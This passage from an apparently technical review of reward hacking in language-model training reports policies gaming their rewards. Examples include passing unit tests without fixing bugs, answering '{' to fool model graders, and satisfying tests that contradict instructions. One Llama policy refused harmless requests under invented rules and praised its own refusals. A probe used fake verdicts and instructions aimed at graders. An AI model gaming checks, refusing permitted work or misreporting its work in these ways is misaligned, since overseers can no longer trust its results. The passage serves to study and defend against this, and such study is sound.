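| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, so the policy had apparently learned wording that this grader scored too highly.

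Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% of the gain to content. Accuracy stayed very low, so much of this share may come from elaborate but mistaken derivations, or other features that survive rephrasing, rather than from better reasoning. The figure is also based on only one small grader and one small policy.

Training against the Qwen grader failed in a different way. This grader checks for the first wrong step, so the researchers scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy had a perfect score and an accuracy of zero. It had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

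Yet the Qwen grader had seemed the safest in a search for strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, a 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork grader's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while the Qwen grader's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Resistance to a deliberate attack did not predict what would happen in training. When the correct final answer is known, a rule can withhold the reward from wrong answers, whatever their step scores.

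### Graders that misread a rubric

Rubrics should reduce the influence of polish, because the grader has to look for particular content. But the score can still be wrong if the grader misreads a criterion or the rubric has the wrong criteria. For example, a criterion might require an answer to tell patients with a fever to see a doctor after three days. A grader that accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" has misread it. If another answer gives the right advice about the doctor but recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and no criterion mentions doses, a grader that applies the rubric correctly will still give it full marks.

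Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. The reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the grader credited. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which is cheap and fairly weak, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both graders with a trusted panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

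Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit, and calculated

wrong-credit rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

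Late in training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new medical credit was false. That share may have risen partly because real improvements were running out, which would leave more of the new credit to the grader's mistakes. But the policy also got worse after step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by that step, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When trained with the strong grader, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

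Training larger models didn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak medical grader, the wrong-credit rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not say. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept in place of the required one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak grader, but in nearly the same proportions, so the two seem to have the same weaknesses.

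The researchers also found a way to tell when the policy has stopped improving without paying for a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer given question) − log P(answer given question and rubric)]

The gap, averaged per token, is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without seeing the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that score. The training grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or nearly the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop. However, the gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is a poor guide.

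### Rubrics that ask for the wrong things

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after medical training with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. Since the same models gave both sets of verdicts, a lack of ability can't explain the difference.

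Without the rubrics, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in every other respect. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they contained more false claims.

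A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. A policy that adds relevant-sounding material therefore gains more than it loses, even if some of that material is false.

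This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. The prompt for the judges without rubrics also told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That probably increased their preference for the untrained model, but anyone building a medical chatbot would presumably want those instructions followed.

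A stronger grader reduced the harm without removing it. Compared with the weak grader, the strong one more than halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and cut it by about four-fifths on science questions. Even so, judges without the rubric preferred the trained science model on only 37.6% of prompts.

### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a judge. They tested four biases on two sets of tasks, which gave the eight cases that Gupta and Joshi's survey counts. Each run used a single bias, and the reward was

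reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score came from an ordinary judge using a rubric, and the bonus was 1 if the answer had the planted feature and 0 if not. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the tasks came from VerInstruct, a set of instructions to follow, and from HealthBench.

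Wang and colleagues considered exploitation to have started once the reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They compared this starting point with how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

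| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

On each task, the policy first exploited the feature most closely associated with good answers. This is probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, as Egashira and colleagues found with trigger phrases. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, which delayed its exploitation but did not prevent it. With only six cases, the pattern is suggestive. The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, possibly because such answers were too rare there.

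Some features also spread more slowly after the policy had found them. Qwen3-4B produced the rewarded format only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On VerInstruct, the format's share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

Because of the delays, a short trial can give false reassurance. Lyu and colleagues trained their policies for 300 steps, which was long enough for a policy to start exploiting a judge designed to accept every unboxed answer. That exploit began at step 150, after about 300 false acceptances. But half of the exploits in the table began after step 300.

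The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. After training on HealthBench with the clean score alone, the policy scored 47.4 on that benchmark. With the bonus added, it scored 36.1, below its starting score of 42.8. Such damage could easily have gone unnoticed on another benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 with the self-praise bonus, compared with 8.5 without it.

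Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs by comparing answers from early and late in a run. It had access to the rewards but not the clean scores. Across the six runs, its best version's estimate of the step at which exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each stage of training separately failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs.

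### Judges that reason

Reasoning before grading might help a judge model recognize polished answers that are wrong or unhelpful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests to a chatbot. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the trusted check and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

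Training with judges that didn't reason produced results that resembled the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues had found. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. With larger judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and fell later, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall.

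Policies trained with judges that had learned to copy GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B itself. A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers would not have predicted whether it would lead to this result. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies late in training |
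|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B earned high scores by refusing harmless requests, which the researchers discovered when they read its answers. It invented a rule that forbade the request, then added an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers found this strategy throughout the roughly 100 examples they inspected. These answers are more deceptive than polished, but they also gain marks through unjustified confidence. The judge's instructions already required very low marks for answers designed to win a high score, and adding more specific warnings did not help.

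The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, against a baseline of 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Style control raised the policy's score from 85.6% to 89.6% instead of exposing the strategy.

The same policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, and policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark. But a Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

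### Whether a stronger grader is the remedy

Replacing a weak grader with a stronger one helps when the weak one misreads its instructions. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger grader removed most of the false credit and prevented the late decline on HealthBench. But if the rubric leaves out criteria, a stronger grader can't supply them, and the designer has to change the rubric, for instance by giving more weight to accuracy and brevity.

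Liu and colleagues' experiments raise a harder problem, which is that a stronger judge may fail without anyone noticing. Their 8-billion-parameter policy fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so a grader isn't safe just because it is more capable than the policy. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may recognise a bogus refusal, but training against them would still favour whatever they overlook.

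Longer reasoning takes more compute and doesn't guarantee safety. Judges that had learned from brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens per verdict, allowed severe reward hacking. The judges whose policies scored well with GPT-OSS-120B had learned from much longer reasoning, averaging 982 tokens for the larger of the two. But the policy trained with the smaller one learned to refuse.

Using a strong model to improve the training judge can also make that model less reliable as a check. GPT-OSS-120B gave low scores to policies that exploited the small judges when those judges had not been trained to imitate its reasoning. When they had, the policies' tricks fooled GPT-OSS-120B too. Imitation may have given the small judges some of its weaknesses, although GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had supplied none of the reasoning. A designer who wants a strong model to audit the results should therefore avoid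 training the working grader to imitate it, and should still read some of the answers, because anyone who had asked for an essay and received one of these refusals would have seen the problem at once.

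## What rule-based checks catch and miss

A program that checks whether the final answer is 42 would give no reward to the invented refusals that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. It checks only the final answer, so confident wording, self-praise and hidden instructions have no effect. The policy can score only by producing an answer that satisfies the rule, as long as it can't edit the program or its tests.

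A fixed program also gives the same verdict every time, which model judges often fail to do. A few lines of code would avoid two errors that *Veritas* (2026) found in the judge for MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 tasks for AI agents. When the judge scored identical input twice, with the randomness setting at zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks, although its instructions allowed them to be up to 5% off.

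### Why DeepSeek used rules, and who followed

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. In the later experiment that sharply raised a model's AIME score, DeepSeek used no neural reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team had observed policies learning to hack these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

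The final R1 model also had to handle general requests, for which the team had no rules. The team used reward models for these, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking. They call it an open problem to train at scale on tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

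Later developers have only partly followed DeepSeek's approach. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models rely on rule-based rewards, while training in medicine, science and open-ended writing relies on rubrics and judges. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) list the Olmo 3 models as trained with both rules and judges, and the Ministral 3 reasoning models as trained with judges alone. They could only presume how OpenAI trained GPT-5, so it is unclear how closely the leading proprietary models follow DeepSeek's approach.

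### An exact check of the wrong property

A program can apply its rule perfectly and still reward bad work, because the rule may not test what the designer cares about. In the access-rule experiments described earlier, Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a policy with a grader that always judged correctly whether the response named the right decision, but did not check how well the response explained it. Nearly every response named the right decision, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. The true score for the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.714.

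### Correct answers that matching rejects

Huang and colleagues found that rules that match final answers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong one, so most of the rules' errors are rejections of correct answers. Trivial differences can cause these rejections. In examples from *TinyV* (2025), a checker rejected "f(x)=2x" because the reference had extra spaces, and "∞" because the reference had "+∞".

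Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, it has certainly made a mistake. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting and other changes to 4,990 answers, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two of these were settings of the open-source library Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting mathematics, and one that reads plain expressions.

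| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up, then string comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Exact, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Unsimplified answers, for which it gave no verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

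Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. Both settings rejected the fraction 1/2, written in LaTeX, when it had a full stop at the end. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers, so a published benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

These percentages don't show how many correct answers a checker would reject in practice, because they depend on Xin's mix of rewritings, and real models don't produce each kind equally often. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of real responses, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Repairing such errors raised a trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. This modest gain fits the earlier finding that a policy can learn to avoid a format that the grader rejects.

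Xin also found a false positive in the configuration that compares numbers. It accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

This tolerance makes sense for a rounded decimal but not for an exact count. If the reference is 9,000, the checker rejects an answer of 9,001 because the relative error is about 0.00011. If the reference is 10,000, it accepts 10,001 because the relative error is exactly 0.0001. The checker accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers in Xin's tests, but that overall rate doesn't show that it accepted all of them when the reference was at least 10,000 and none when it was smaller.

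Checkers can also be too lenient about where they find the answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested Math-Verify on 60 cases that a checker should reject, and Math-Verify accepted ten. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could read only 76 of the 100 cases in the full test, while Math-Verify could read 90. Part of the stricter checker's apparent accuracy therefore came from handling fewer formats.

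### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Some tasks have many correct answers, so a checker tests what an answer does instead of comparing its text with a reference. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle describes several trains and which way each one goes, east or west, and the solver must write a general rule that explains the difference. Since the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker runs the submitted rule on the puzzle's trains and tests whether it gives the right directions.

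Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But "train0 goes east" also gives the right result for both trains, even though it explains nothing and doesn't predict which way a third train goes.

The fix is to test the same answer again after changing the names. In the second version, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars become c1 and c2, but the colours and directions stay the same.

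| Submitted answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Passes | Fails |

A general rule doesn't depend on the trains' names, so it passes both before and after the trains are renamed. The other two answers use the old names, so they fail after the renaming. The third answer looks like a general rule, and GPT-5 produced a longer version of it that lists individual cars.

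Of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano passed 184 this way and found a genuine rule for only 3%. The full GPT-5 solved half of them properly and used the shortcut once. With more reasoning, GPT-5 Mini used the shortcut more often on these puzzles, from never at low effort to 18 times at medium effort and 59 times at high effort. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with rule-based rewards never used the shortcut.

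That comparison is only suggestive, since the models differ in many ways and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its own. They got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the check on renamed puzzles. The gap between the two scores stayed near zero with the renamed check, but with the original checker it opened at around step 250 and grew to about 3.5 points out of 10.

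The experiment covers one type of puzzle, with one run for each checker. Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A policy could instead list every eastbound train by the colour and length of each of its cars, and this answer would still pass after the renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch it.

### Thin unit tests

Unit tests have a similar weakness, because they check only a few chosen inputs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch applied database security settings only to the file names in the test.

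Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The models also saw part of the official fix, which a policy in training would not. (Other papers still quote a rate of about 28.5% from Rajan's first version, which mistakenly included tasks where the only passing patches were the correct fix.)

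Weak tests also inflate the scores of agents that were not told to cheat. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark, which rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The highest score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

Adding tests can make a grader reject correct answers if the tests require details that the task never mentioned. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the official fix's particular behaviour. They revised or removed those tests. Hand-written tests can also miss incomplete fixes. *Veritas* examined DeepSWE, whose hand-written tests are meant to accept any working solution, by deleting one piece of the official fix at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks,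 this produced an incomplete patch that still got full marks.

Thin tests do not necessarily ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about 105 different tests per task. The thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions of the model scored within 0.20 points of each other on new tasks. A manual audit confirmed that 47.57% of the false positives that the thin tests rewarded were wrong programs.

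The damage may have been small because each task let through different wrong programs, so the policy had no single trick to learn. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share did not grow during training. Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained them for 400 steps, so larger policies might behave differently. Capable models can aim at the tests instead of the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave four leading models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and the models satisfied the tests in 78% to 100% of cases.

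### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent can sometimes pass without attempting the task. Some airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes because it leaves the booking unchanged, just as a refusal would.

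Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused could close this gap. In seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had succeeded. On one of these, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task.

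### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof removes the gaps that finite tests leave, because a theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them. But someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for faulty translations in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Its programs checked about 10,000 problems across 13 versions of these benchmarks and reported 4,833 possible faults. That total is not an error rate, because many of the reports are only warnings and a problem that appears in several versions is counted more than once. The programs proved that 398 of the faults were real. Half of those came from the use of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without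 proof, so if one asserts the result a solver is supposed to prove, the solver can cite the axiom instead of proving the result.

Other statements were too easy. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal. Several formal versions left out the second part.

A more subtle error gave one theorem an impossible assumption. The original problem concerned an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N letters but not at any shorter interval. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a repeat interval, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no sequence can meet the condition. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a solver could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. If a proof had to pass a proof checker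 to earn a training reward, this one would pass.

Faulty statements can also make a problem impossible. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, which can turn a true claim about ordinary subtraction into a false one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that no one could have proved as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, the scores fell because its faulty statements had been too weak. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, its scores can look plausible but measure very little.

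The same problem affects research mathematics. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Paul Erdős's Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. No one noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

The software around the proof checker can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let some unfinished proofs appear successful, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community now offers a stricter program for checking submitted proofs.

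One way to look for empty or contradictory statements is to try to prove more than they should allow. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a geometry result that its authors checked in Lean, at first assuming some results from earlier papers. If those assumptions contradicted each other, Lean would accept a proof of anything. The authors therefore had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result that they believed was out of reach. The agent failed, which is reassuring but not conclusive. It did find false claims in two of the earlier papers, and the authors later replaced assumptions with formal proofs.

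### Errors that move to the specification

Rule-based checks remove errors that come from how an answer reads, such as favoring polished writing or obeying a hidden instruction. The designer must still decide which formats count as equal, which inputs to test and what the formal statement should be. Mistakes in those decisions become part of the grader before training begins, and they recur every time the same answer appears.

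That consistency makes some of the mistakes easier to find before training. Zhang collected 16 answers to each programming task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the thin tests but failed the fuller set. The tasks with the most such answers were largely the ones that rewarded wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This took little computing power but required the fuller set of tests.

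Without such a comparison, a faulty specification can go unnoticed. Arunkumar and colleagues deleted a single access rule from a grader's copy of the rules, and the grader then gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of all possible situations. The grader still ran normally and its decisions were consistent, so only someone with the complete rules could have discovered the error.

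## Combining verdicts from rules and models

Rules that match answers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting good answers, and model-based graders mostly err by accepting bad ones, so it is natural to use both. Researchers call the result a hybrid grader, but they use that name for two designs with opposite effects. In an either-accepts design, an answer passes if the rule or the model accepts it. In a both-must-accept design, it passes only if both do. (A designer can also combine numerical scores, by weighting them or by letting one check gate the other.)

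Suppose the correct answer is 1/2 and the policy writes "one half". A string-matching rule rejects this and a model accepts it, so the answer passes if one acceptance is enough and fails if both are required. If the policy writes "{" and the model accepts that too, the rule still rejects it, so each design treats "{" the same way as "one half". No way of combining these verdicts can separate the two answers, so the designer has to improve the rule or the model.

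### The error rates of each design

Let p₁ and n₁ be the rule's false positive and false negative rates, and p₂ and n₂ the model's. If the two make their errors independently, the combined rates are

Either accepts: false positives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), false negatives n₁n₂

Both must accept: false positives p₁p₂, false negatives 1 − (1 − n₁)(1 − n₂)

The table uses a rule that accepts 1% of bad answers and rejects 14% of good ones, and a model that misjudges 10% of each. J is Youden's index, the share of the training signal that remains after random errors. The last column applies when one answer in five is good.

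| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1.0% | 14.0% | 0.85 | 96% |
| Model alone | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 69% |
| Either accepts | 10.9% | 1.4% | 0.88 | 69% |
| Both must accept | 0.1% | 22.6% | 0.77 | 99% |

J is highest when either check can accept an answer and lowest when both must accept it. If all the errors were random, a policy should therefore learn fastest when either check can accept, even though three in ten rewards would go to bad answers.

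Giving rejected answers a second chance raises J only if

n₁(1 − n₂) > p₂(1 − p₁)

The left side is the share of good answers that the rule rejects but the model accepts, here 12.6%. The right side is the same share of bad answers, here 9.9%. A weaker model can easily fail this test. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the rule's and the model's errors were independent, adding the model would recover 8.7% of the correct answers but admit 33.6% of the wrong ones, so J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65.

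The corresponding condition for requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer is p₁(1 − p₂) > n₂(1 − n₁). Requiring both makes little sense when the rule accepts only 1% of bad answers, because that leaves almost none for the model to reject. It makes more sense when the rule accepts many bad answers, as a rule that checks only formatting does.

In practice, the two graders' errors are rarely independent, because an answer in an unusual form may confuse both. With the rates in the table, the either-accepts design could reject between 0% and 10% of good answers, depending on how much the errors overlap, but its false positive rate would stay between 10% and 11%. Whatever the overlap, an either-accepts design accepts at least as many bad answers as the more lenient of its two checks, and a both-must-accept design rejects at least as many good answers as the stricter one.

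Once a policy finds a wrong answer that the model always accepts, p₂ for that answer is 1. The either-accepts design then always accepts it, while the both-must-accept design accepts it only as often as the rule does. For an answer such as "{" to a mathematics problem, that is practically never. If the rule is the one that always accepts a wrong answer, the either-accepts design still always accepts it, and the both-must-accept design relies entirely on the model to reject it.

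### Giving rejected mathematics answers a second chance

Huang and colleagues tested the either-accepts design, in a form that runs the model only after the rule has rejected an answer. They first measured three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct at least 99% of the time. But the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average over four mathematics datasets, and the other two accepted about 93%. On general science questions, the three accepted between 35% and 58% of the correct answers.

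The rules' recall also fell as the models writing the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misclassify more often. If so, a rule that works well early in training may reject a growing share of correct answers as the model being trained improves.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a grader, rechecked the answers that the rule had rejected. On the DeepScaleR dataset, the better rule alone missed 6.5% of correct answers and the model alone missed 22.6%. Combining them reduced the share missed to 3.2%, about half the rule's rate. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have missed only 1.5%, but the model also missed half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected. The combination also lowered precision, from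 99.5% to 98.6% on DeepScaleR and from 98.8% to 95.4% on the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using different graders. The mathematics scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. General-Verifier is the trained grader from earlier sections.

| Grader in training | Mathematics, trained on DeepScaleR | Mathematics, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science |
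|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

When the untrained model rechecked answers the rule had rejected, the policy scored 2.3 points higher than with the rule alone. AIME 2024 competition problems contributed most to this gain, with the score rising from 15.3 to 20.4. Longer training with the rule alone did not close the gap. The benefit was larger in science, where the rule missed more than half of the correct answers.

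### The collapse after fine-tuning

The last row of the table shows an attempt to improve the second grader. Huang and colleagues collected about 20,000 examples in which the 1.5B model reached the same verdict as GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on them. Among answers that the rule rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

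To detect reward hacking, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, its grades matched the training reward until about step 450. The training reward then surged, while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse. The grader that supplied the training reward failed sooner on the other datasets, at around step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and around step 200 in science, where the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

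The policy had learned to answer with either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of gibberish. The rule correctly rejected these answers, but that only passed them on to the model grader. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the grader treated this as a set containing 0.3, then equated a set containing one number with the number itself. It had apparently put the reference answer inside the policy's bracket. Similar confusion between reference and response might also explain why judges accept blank answers.

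An ordinary accuracy test did not predict that only one of the two training runs would collapse. On DeepScaleR answers, the full hybrid had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3% with the fine-tuned model, almost the same as the 98.6% and 96.8% it had with the untrained one.

### A probe with thirteen kinds of bad answer

Huang and colleagues next tested graders directly with 13 kinds of bad answer on 471 DeepScaleR problems. Some were the symbols and gibberish the policy had found. Others were words such as "Correct", fake verdicts, instructions to the grader, and claims to have checked the answer step by step. The table shows how often selected graders accepted them.

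| Grader | Average over 13 kinds | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.1% | 0.4% |

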